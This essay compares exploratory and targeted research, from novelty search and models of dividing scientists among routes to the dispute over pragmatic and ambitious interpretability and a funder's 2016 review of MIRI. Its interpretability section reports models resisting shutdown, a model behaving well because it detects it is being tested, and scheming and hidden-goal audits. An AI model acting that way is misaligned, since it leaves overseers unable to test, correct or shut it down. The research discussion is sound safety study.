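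*Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) compared novelty search with a random sample of 5,000 controllers as ways to discover different kinds of group behaviour, and the random sample sometimes did as well or better. More than a decade after novelty search appeared, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux wrote in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) that the reasons for its success were still not well understood.

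### From mazes to science

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to human achievement. They accept that setting an objective and measuring progress works for modest aims, such as a better golf swing. For ambitious aims, they think it often misleads, because the discoveries that lead to a great result seldom look like it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that in search, the more ambitious the objective, the less a score based on it indicates which way to go.

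Some evidence on exploratory and targeted search comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones the program should alter next. People arrived at recognisable images, such as a car, without having set out to make them. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley used some of these images as targets and ran the same kind of algorithm, this time selecting pictures for their resemblance to the target. The algorithm generally failed to produce the images again.

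The experiment shows that a particular lucky find is hard to repeat on purpose. It doesn't show how often open-ended search produces something people need, because the experiment began with images that visitors had already found. The studies that traced breakthroughs backwards have the same weakness.

The maze result is also narrower than the book's conclusion. Lehman and Stanley's robots failed because they were scored on straight-line distance to the goal, which is a poor measure of progress in a maze. A score that measured distance along the corridors would have led them to the goal. Stanley and Lehman could reply that nobody knows how to write the better score for an ambitious goal, which seems right when the decisive step is unknown. But scientists who have a goal can do more than follow a score. They can work out why an approach is failing and what a successful one would have to do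 differently, as complexity theorists have done with P versus NP, whereas the evolutionary algorithm can only alter networks and try again.

Science is also more like the maze without its outer walls, because there are always new things to measure. Novelty search needed about 35,000 tries on average to solve the hard maze, while a funder may be able to afford only ten projects.

In their 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective. They suggested using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective to improve it. Their experiments support a similarly modest conclusion for research fields, that it is worth paying some people to do something clearly different if many groups have been improving the same score for years and the goal seems no closer.

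### Dividing researchers among rival routes

The philosopher Philip Kitcher tried to calculate how many people should do something different from the rest. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses them, and the structure remains unsolved.

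Kitcher supposes that if n researchers work on a route, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn)).

Here p is the chance that the route would succeed with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher also assumes that the two routes can't both succeed, so the chance that either one succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

Suppose ten researchers can choose between two routes. With n researchers on a route, the chance of success is 0.7(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for the better route and 0.2(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for the worse one. Each extra person on a route halves the gap between its current chance and its maximum.

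| On the better route | On the worse route | Chance that one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70% |
| 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 7 | 3 | 87% |
| 6 | 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 87% |

The tenth researcher on the better route adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but would add ten points by being the first on the worse one. With N researchers in all, the best number for the better route is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

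In this example k is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the formula gives 5.9. Putting five, six or seven people on the better route gives about the same chance of success, but leaving the worse route empty lowers it substantially.

A small field with a very hard problem may do best to put everyone on the better route. Under Kitcher's formula, splitting up is better only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. If k were 0.1, so that each person made only a small difference, all ten should take the better route.

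The shape of the curve matters even more. Kitcher also considers routes that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve little before progress speeds up. Suppose it takes all ten researchers to bring either route to its full potential. On Kitcher's curve for this case, the six-and-four split gives only a 52% chance of success, while putting everyone on the better route still gives 70%. Anyone arguing for spreading a field's effort therefore has to estimate how much a small team could achieve on each route, which is hard for a route nobody has tried.

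### Why individuals may not choose the best split

If all researchers care only about personally finding the right answer, they will all choose the better route and nobody will take the other one. Kitcher argues that Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it doesn't solve this problem. The distinction allows a chemist to believe in one route and work on another, but someone who wants true beliefs for themselves would normally pursue the better-supported theory as well. Working on the weaker one begins to make sense only when they consider what their colleagues are doing.

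Personal ambition can lead researchers to divide themselves between routes in a way that improves the community's chance of success. Suppose one person gets the credit for a discovery, and everyone on the successful route is equally likely to be that person. With all ten researchers on the better route, each has about a 7% chance of the credit. Someone who moves to the empty route has a 10% chance. A second person would have a 7.5% chance after moving but 7.8% by staying, so the split stays at nine and one. The community's chance of success has risen from 70% to 80% without anyone intending it, but it is still short of 88%.

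Scientists compete under a *priority rule*, which gives all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains the rule as a way to steer scientists towards the research programmes where they will most benefit society. A second discovery of the same thing is usually worth little, so the rule gives no credit for it. By the same reasoning, the rule suits cases such as vaccines less well, because a second vaccine may be very useful.

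In the ten-researcher example, the best split would be stable if each person's credit matched how much they added to the overall chance of success, because nobody would gain by switching routes. The sixth person on the better route adds 1.1 percentage points and would add only 0.6 on the other. The fourth person on the worse route adds 1.25 points and would add only 0.5 on the better one.

In practice, researchers would have to know both curves and how many people were on each route. They may also have to come up with the routes as they go, like the solver in Wu's model. The forum post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* objects to Kitcher's account of ambitious scientists because competition for credit also gives people a reason to publish false results.

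Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, doubts that individual incentives alone determine who studies what, because institutions inside and outside science also have an effect. For example, a funder can pay four people to pursue the less popular approach.

### Simulated scientists on a landscape

In Kitcher's model, researchers choose between two routes they already know about. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon published a model in 2009 in which scientists have to find the good approaches. Their "epistemic landscape" is a grid on which each square is an approach to a topic and its height represents how significant the results would be. Two hills rise from a flat plain. The simulated scientists start in different places and can see only the squares next to them.

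Some of these scientists are "followers", who prefer approaches that others have already tried, and others are "mavericks", who avoid them. Weisberg and Muldoon found that mavericks explored the hills much more effectively, and that adding a few mavericks to a population of followers improved the results. A population made up entirely of mavericks did best, so the model supports unconventional research more than a division of labour.

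J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson disputed both findings in 2015, arguing that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy and that errors had led Weisberg and Muldoon to their conclusions about dividing labour. They also tested more complicated landscapes and concluded that learning from other scientists is not reliably useful on them.

In the same year, Johanna Thoma objected that the original model was unrealistic in ways that favoured mavericks. In her version, scientists are less confined to neighbouring approaches, and a mix of those who open up new areas and those who work through them can do better than either kind alone.

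These results depend on the shape of the landscape and on what the scientists can see, and no one has measured either for a real field. A landscape with two smooth hills favors mavericks because they have only a limited area to cover, much as the maze's outer walls helped novelty search by limiting where it could go. The simulations can be used to check whether an argument for diversity works under its own assumptions, but a funder can't use them to decide how many mavericks to support.

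### Why researchers may ask questions that are too narrow

The models so far treat each route or approach as something that can succeed or fail. A discovery can also make later research easier, but its author may get no reward for that. Carnehl and Schneider's *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) uses this to explain why researchers stay too close to what is already known.

One model places all possible questions along a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers. Beyond the last question with a known answer, uncertainty (the variance of the best guess) equals the distance d from that question. In a gap of length X between two known answers, uncertainty at distance d from either end is d(X − d)/X, which is greatest in the middle. Society acts on its best guess wherever uncertainty is below a limit q, and it gains more when uncertainty is lower.

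Adding up these gains gives the value of answering a question at distance d from the edge of knowledge. For distances up to 4q it is

d − d²/(6q),

which is greatest at d = 3q, where it equals 1.5q. A closer question opens up less new ground. A more distant one leaves the middle of the gap too uncertain to be of much use, and at 6q the immediate value is only about 1.15q.

Researchers in the model choose a question less than 3q from existing knowledge, because a given chance of success takes more effort when the answer is more uncertain. They are rewarded for the immediate value of a discovery but not for helping anyone later. In one of Carnehl and Schneider's examples, they advance about 2.1q at a time.

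Suppose a funder can direct only the first researcher, who then succeeds. If the funder asks for a step of 3q, the next researcher adds a step of 2.1q, and if that also succeeds, the two discoveries are worth about 2.87q together. If the funder asks for a "moonshot" of 6q, the next researcher has a known answer on each side and chooses the question in the middle. Answering it leaves two gaps of 3q, worth 3q in total. The moonshot loses the funder about 0.35q in the first period and gains about 0.13q in every later one, so the gains outweigh the loss after about three more periods. The second researcher is also less likely to fail after a moonshot, because the uncertainty about the middle question is 1.5q, compared with 2.1q for the next step outwards.

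Researchers who ignore those who come later don't necessarily choose questions that are too narrow. If research cost nothing, everyone would choose 3q and succeed, and moonshots would bring no benefit. If research is very expensive, the researchers who should fill the gap a moonshot leaves will probably fail, so the funder should again ask for 3q. Moonshots are worthwhile only when the cost is in between, the funder is patient, and the moonshot is within reach of later work. In the cases Carnehl and Schneider could solve, a funder who rarely gets to intervene should finish filling an old gap before paying for another moonshot.

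The model is about the steady growth of useful knowledge, and all its questions are equally important. In a search for a decisive step, however, most of the value may arrive at once, and nobody can measure how far away a question is. A distant result is useful in the model because other people connect it to what they already know, so a funder can check whether anyone would be able and willing to make that connection.

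Some evidence suggests that researchers play safe. Carnehl and Schneider cite a 2015 study by Jacob Foster and colleagues, which found that conservative strategies were more common than risky ones in biomedical chemistry. They also cite work by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein on structural biology, where research consortia made more novel discoveries than university researchers, but of lower immediate value. This difference fits the model, in which people who don't need quick results can choose more distant questions. But it may also reflect what funders asked for. In the protein programme that Zhuo studied, the NIH regularly picked families of novel proteins for the laboratories to work on.

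## The dispute over exploratory and targeted interpretability research

Since 2025, AI alignment researchers have argued about how far curiosity should guide *interpretability*, the study of how a neural network produces its outputs. A network's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular input. Researchers can read all of these numbers, but a single one rarely means anything alone. The most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer the whole network into an algorithm a person can follow. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared this to building an MRI scanner that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Such a tool would be most useful for a model that behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched, because behavioural tests may miss its bad behaviour.

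A prominent Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda worked towards this goal until 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, explains why the team stopped. The team now picks problems that bear directly on making very capable AI go well and measures its progress on proxy tasks. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within a week, defending the original goal.

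Neither side is purely exploratory or purely targeted. Nanda's team still starts some projects out of curiosity, and Gao has a definite goal but leaves open much of how people would use the result.

### Sparse autoencoders and what their scores measured

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these patterns. It takes a list of activations x and computes a much longer list of "features" f, most of them zero, from which it rebuilds a copy x̂:

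f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, V, b and c are numbers that the autoencoder learns. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … ),

with the columns of V held to a fixed length. The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "legal language".

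To judge the copy, researchers can replace the real activations with it and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 3, rises to 10 if the activations are deleted, and is 3.35 with the copy. The copy has then recovered (10 − 3.35) / (10 − 3), or 95%, of the lost performance. In 2024 the DeepMind team found designs that did better on measures like this with the same number of active features, and the team had no failures when it applied the method to frontier models.

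But nobody knew how small the error had to be. The missing 5% might be noise, or it might include whatever the model does when it deceives someone. It probably wasn't all noise, because researchers kept finding concepts in larger autoencoders that were missing from smaller ones. A better copy was weak evidence of progress on safety by the Bayesian test, since researchers could have expected one whether or not the method was useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024.

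The team learned more when it applied the autoencoders to specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. They did help people discover things they weren't looking for, such as that models represent internally whether they can recall facts about a person or place. Nanda concluded that autoencoders are good for generating hypotheses but do worse than much simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

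One such tool fixed a problem in testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but only because it had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Anthropic researchers recorded its activations on a prompt saying that it was in a test and one saying that it was talking to a real user. They took the difference, called a *steering vector*, and subtracted it while the model was running. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts. Google DeepMind admits that the vector might have caused some of the bad behaviour, if it also contained concepts related to misalignment, but doesn't think this happened.

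These results are a good reason to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, but a weaker reason to give up on reverse-engineering, since autoencoders were only one route to it. The team also had other reasons. When someone disables one component of a network, other components partly compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret, and modern models do much of their work through long written reasoning and outside tools. The team thinks one more researcher would usually do more good elsewhere, though it doesn't claim that reverse-engineering is impossible or should stop.

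### From a theory of change to a proxy task

For a focused project, the team starts with a theory of change and picks a nearer goal that would advance it, which it calls a "North Star". It then looks for a proxy task to attempt on today's models. In the Claude example, the theory of change is that people need to be able to test whether future models are aligned. The nearer goal is to stop models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in one current model. A researcher should choose a different task if success on it wouldn't persuade them that they were closer to the nearer goal.

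The team tries the simplest methods first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers just read its written reasoning. The model seemed confused by its instructions to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the same wording, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

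An exploratory project starts from a promising setting instead of a proxy task. The setting should resemble future systems and be useful under several theories of change. Models that reason at length are one example. Toy models and very small language models don't qualify, because their quirks may not carry over. Researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, which the team tries to keep to two weeks, and stop every few days to review what they have found. At the end they look for a proxy task that would show the finding is real and useful. If they can't find one, they should move on or extend the project once, with another fixed limit. The limit applies only to the approach, so they can also try a different approach to the same problem.

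The team allows researchers to choose the test after making a discovery. This is sensible for exploration but weakens the evidence, much as selective reporting does. The team's work on known and unknown people shows how to reduce the problem. There are many ways to disturb a model so that it stops saying "I don't know", so finding one would mean little. But the researchers found their features through a search that made no reference to refusing to answer, so the features' effect on whether the model refused was stronger evidence.

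Google DeepMind also warns against optimising too hard for the proxy. Suppose 95 of the 100 lies in a test set include reasoning such as "I should lie now". A detector that only looks for such admissions will catch 95% of them, but none from a model that lies without admitting it. The same weakness affected a well-regarded experiment in which teams had to discover a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. The teams could search a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Developers of a real model might have no such documents to find.

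The Claude result, the DeepMind team's main example, came from researchers who don't quite follow this procedure. Jack Lindsey, who led that work at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and he worries about focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team considers his group unusually successful at exploration and thinks the group is justified in relaxing the rules, but doubts that most readers would be. This is some evidence that final tests matter more than using a proxy task to direct the work.

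### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares current methods to debugging a program with print statements. Each one reveals a little, but together they can give a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows a programmer all at once which assumptions were wrong. Full understanding of a model would similarly help people distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, for example when they suspect the model of scheming.

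Gao also argues that knowing why a safety method works is the best guide to when it will stop working. Future systems will probably look very different from today's, and a steering vector that works for unknown reasons may fail on them without warning. Some evidence for this comes from the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, in which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that steering vectors often work less well on tasks related to, but different from, the ones that produced them.

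Gao thinks DeepMind's complaint about poor feedback doesn't apply to ambitious work in general, because the field has measures that it is nowhere near exhausting. In one, researchers write an explanation of when a feature activates, replace the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs well. Another tests *circuits*, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour. The strictest version, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter.

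According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room for progress. But when every method scores zero, researchers can't tell which is closer to success, so in the meantime they have to rely on weaker measures, which are easier to satisfy without understanding the model.

### Circuits in sparse networks

Gao's main evidence comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activation.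 These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model must produce the closing mark.

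Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 symbols but only 0.02 among 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and both it and ordinary models of similar ability did. The successful prediction is strong evidence that the researchers understood the circuit. The test would also count as a proxy task by DeepMind's standards, which allow for testing a prediction about a model's behaviour.

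These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so nobody can build a frontier model this way. Gao and colleagues hope to find patterns in small models that recur in large ones, and have tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one so that changes to the first carry over to the second. In two early tests, changing the sparse model shifted the ordinary model's answer in the expected direction, though the effect was weaker in one test. The researchers admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

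A small circuit can also be the wrong explanation. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then tested whether the circuits matched what the model was doing. One test used a nonsense task in which the right next word was "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate. It had about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for the sensible version of the task, which used "she" and "he".

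In another test, the model had to choose the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model also did well when both names had the same gender, so it must have been matching the first name. Many of the circuits relied on the second name instead and failed on those sentences.

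Drori blames the search method rather than the sparse models, and a change Drori made to the method may have caused some of the trouble. Drori set the unused parts to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful. DeepMind's team had made much the same mistake with autoencoders. In both cases, researchers improved a number that was easy to measure without knowing whether it tracked what they wanted.

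### Whether anyone could fully understand a model

The first commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is unattainable. If it means being able to answer any question about a model, a person would have to hold all of the model's detail in their head. Unlimited time for each question wouldn't help, because being sure of an answer would still require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Researchers could settle for explanations that are only more reliable than the alternatives, but the commenter saw little reason to call that work ambitious. The commenter still liked most of the research and wanted it to continue.

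I think this objection works against the slogan but is weaker against the research. People can understand a car engine well enough to predict many of its failures without knowing the position of every atom. Whether a partial explanation is good enough depends on how much it leaves out and whether the missing part could contain something dangerous.

Another commenter gave a reason to prefer the ambitious version even if it stays incomplete. If developers use a signal inside the model to reject bad behaviour, training may teach the model to hide the signal. With a deeper explanation, developers might be able to find the cause of the behaviour and fix that instead. The commenter considered a research agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. By that standard, a two-week limit would be much too strict for the agenda as a whole,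 though not necessarily for each approach within it.

### Breakthroughs without a theory of change

A researcher who commented on DeepMind's post rejected its way of choosing projects. The researcher argued that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that a theory of change for the biggest breakthroughs is almost impossible to state in advance. In this view, Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. This would have been even harder if the work had been required to pay off within ten years.

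Another commenter replied that the great majority of progress comes from incremental, engineering-style work, including a lot of academic science. The commenter concluded that anyone who thinks such work can greatly reduce the risk from AI should lean towards it. The critic answered that incremental work may help, but only with luck, and that people can't be confident that their contribution is positive unless they are attempting something more principled.

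Newton and Darwin are poor evidence for the critic's side because they leave out the failures, as did the studies that traced breakthroughs backwards. The reply doesn't settle the matter either, because most progress could be incremental even if the few results that mattered most were not.

The disagreement depends largely on whether alignment has a decisive step. If it does, modest improvements may never add up to it. One defender of DeepMind's approach did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought many partial measures could greatly reduce the risk. A theory of change for interpretability should state whether it assumes a decisive step.

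In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team aims to use incomplete explanations to investigate particular incidents, and gives up on proving that a model is aligned. If a model put a security flaw into monitoring software, for example, researchers would try to find out whether it was scheming or confused. Gathering enough evidence about one event is far more achievable than guaranteeing everything the model might do, but it helps only if someone notices the incident before it does too much damage.

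The team concedes that its approach may sacrifice breakthroughs for quick results, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. They want some researchers to do it, but suspect that the field already does too much because researchers enjoy it. They give no figures for how many people work on each kind of research, and admit they find it hard to tell whether too many work on ambitious reverse-engineering.

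Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also helped bring about the AI systems that people now worry about. The critic replied that, with the rise of deep learning, researchers had paused their attempt to understand intelligence and worked on improving scores instead. That may be true, but the critic conceded that such a story is easy to fit to events afterwards.

### Training an AI to interpret another AI

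Jacob Steinhardt thinks both sides are partly right. His *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant on a task that it can do well only by learning how another model works, such as predicting the model's behaviour from its activations. In his group's version, one part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another part uses only that list to answer questions about what the model will do. People can read the list, and the assistant can improve with more data and computing power.

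The task gives measurable feedback, as DeepMind wants, and encourages the assistant to learn as much as it can about the model, as Gao wants. But even if the assistant came to understand the model completely, people would get only its answers and the list of concepts, and they would still have to check that the labels meant what they seemed to mean.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, raises a similar worry about systems that describe a model's activations in ordinary language, because the description can include thoughts the model never had. It argues more broadly that DeepMind's approach judges research by both how much it adds to understanding and how much it improves some result, and that the second criterion will crowd out the first. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but researchers who do it have to compete with methods that don't require it,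 so only the work that performs best on the chosen result survives.

Researchers who want to suppress a behaviour today are right to drop a method that works less well than a better prompt. The complaint is stronger when applied to findings that have no use yet. DeepMind accepts a successful prediction as a proxy task, so some of this work qualifies, but it also wants the prediction to be relevant to a safety goal that someone can already name.

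### What each side has produced since

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list what DeepMind's interpretability researchers have done with the new approach. The researchers worked on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and helped Google deploy protections against misuse of Gemini. They built agents that quickly report how a safety technique has changed a model, and several other alignment projects have used these agents. They also released a new set of sparse autoencoders for outside researchers, so they haven't abandoned the tool altogether.

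Ambitious researchers have made progress too, mostly on small models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) divided a language model's weights into simpler components, including weights in the attention layers, which had given earlier methods trouble. They consider the method more or less ready for models that people care about, though their model has 67 million weights and one with a trillion would be about 15,000 times as large. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon project, tried to retrain the same model using these components and got better results after changing only the component whose label mentioned only German. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models,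 far more than in ordinary models.

Some findings are awkward for both sides. Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's ordinary neurons can describe its computations about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. This supports DeepMind's advice to try the simple method first, since researchers had put years into autoencoders partly because they thought neurons were unsuitable. But Arora and colleagues used the neurons to trace circuits, the kind of work DeepMind had moved away from.

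In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still found that ambitious results came mainly from small, controlled settings, and that nobody knew how well they would transfer to frontier models. They recommended the pragmatic approach to people who need safety measures soon, and the ambitious one to people who want to eventually guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour.

One year of results doesn't strongly favour either side. Google DeepMind has more to show in working products, but Gao never doubted that less ambitious methods would produce results sooner. Both sides would also have expected the progress on small models. A more informative result would be a method from the ambitious side beating probes and steering vectors at a safety task on a frontier model, which Google DeepMind says it would welcome. Gao's argument would also gain support if those simpler tools suddenly failed on a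 new generation of models and only people who understood the internals could explain why.

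## How one funder judged MIRI's foundational agenda

Funders often have to decide whether to support a research agenda decades before anyone could know if it will contribute to a solution. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy faced this decision about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studied the mathematics of reasoning and agency. The case is unusually easy to examine because the foundation published its reasons and many of the expert reviews it relied on, and MIRI had written down beforehand what it expected the reviewers to say.

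### What MIRI wanted to understand

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the agenda. Its largest part, "highly reliable agent designs", concerns how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about.

One topic was logical uncertainty. Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, but arithmetic determines it, so ordinary probability theory assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to the claim that it is 7. A sensible person would say about 1/10, and MIRI wanted rules that allow such answers. Another topic was how a program could justifiably trust a smarter version of itself, given that Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. MIRI also studied how an agent should choose when exact copies of it face the same choice.

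Soares and Fallenstein defend this work with an analogy from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of such a search it would be hard to justify trusting a practical chess program. MIRI hoped to do for general intelligence what Shannon did for chess. Soares and Fallenstein accept that engineers have often built things first and found the theory later, but they thought this too dangerous when mistakes could be catastrophic.

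The analogy assumes that the theory will apply to the machines. Practical chess programs did search game trees, but nobody knew in 2014 whether advanced AI would resemble an ideal reasoner closely enough for a theory of one to apply.

### Four theories of change for one agenda

People who thought MIRI's work mattered disagreed about why. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, found four arguments for the work, which amount to four theories of change.

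The most modest argument, *incidental utility*, is that the research teaches people something relevant to safety, such as how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI system fail. An occasional insight of this kind would count as success, but the argument gives a funder no reason to prefer MIRI's agenda to any other.

*Deconfusion* is more ambitious. On this view, people are so confused about concepts such as agency that trying to align an advanced AI is like trying to reach the Moon before anyone has invented calculus. The research succeeds if it lets people clearly state problems they could previously describe only vaguely, even if it never yields a finished theory. MIRI's staff have mostly argued along these lines.

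*Precise specification* requires a theory exact enough to build an aligned AI from the ground up. Progress would be pieces of theory that fit together into a design. *Prediction* requires a theory that researchers can use to predict roughly how any AI will behave, even one that nobody understands. An early sign of progress could be a correct prediction about an existing neural network. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, though some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts it.

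Critics also have to specify which argument they are disputing. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts that MIRI's theories will ever be precise, and thinks that imprecise ones are too many steps removed from real AI systems to help align them. His objection counts against deconfusion and precise specification, but not against incidental utility. Wei Dai has defended decision theory research for its incidental utility, but he also worries that it could speed up AI in general and leave less time for alignment.

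### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about programs that reason about themselves. MIRI favoured work by newer staff at the foundation's request, because the foundation wanted to know what additional hires might contribute.

The foundation had two of its four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei) read each of the four papers. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, a method called logical induction, was still confidential and not yet written up, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the foundation, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

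The outside reviewers judged whether the results were new, how hard they would be to reproduce, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning with limited computation. Only the advisers judged whether the work would reduce the risk from AI.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how much judgments of the research differed. One paper presented software that can check proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any chosen depth. Its outside reviewer called it an important milestone and guessed that only about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. An adviser thought it was the most impressive MIRI work he knew of, but "less promising than usual" as safety research, because he expected AI systems to rely on heuristics instead of proving theorems.

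Another paper dealt with learning to make predictions when the correct answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. A second reviewer found gaps in the proofs that could probably be fixed, and estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to replicate the results and a month or two to write them up correctly.

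The reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive overall, with the notable exception of the proof-checking paper. The foundation compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers mostly doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That term means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

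### Why it paid anyway

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It made the grant mainly because it doubted its own verdict on the research. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. If the research turned out to be valuable, few other funders were likely to have supported it.

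Other reasons had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing in depth about value alignment since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and the foundation thought it might again do good in ways that were hard to predict. It also wanted to reward MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. However, it believed MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

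The foundation thought a case could be made for any amount up to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that would best signal its attitude. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To renew the grant then, it would probably need a stronger and more easily checked case for the research's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

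### MIRI's predictions and reply

Before sending out the papers, the foundation asked MIRI to predict the reviews. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes Soares's predictions. He put the chance that outside reviewers would call the paper on delayed answers good at 8%, "meh" at 57% and bad at 35%. He gave the proof-checking paper only a 10% chance of "good", so its reception was better than he expected. He would have been quite surprised if anyone had called the delayed-answers result incorrect. He conceded that its proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications.

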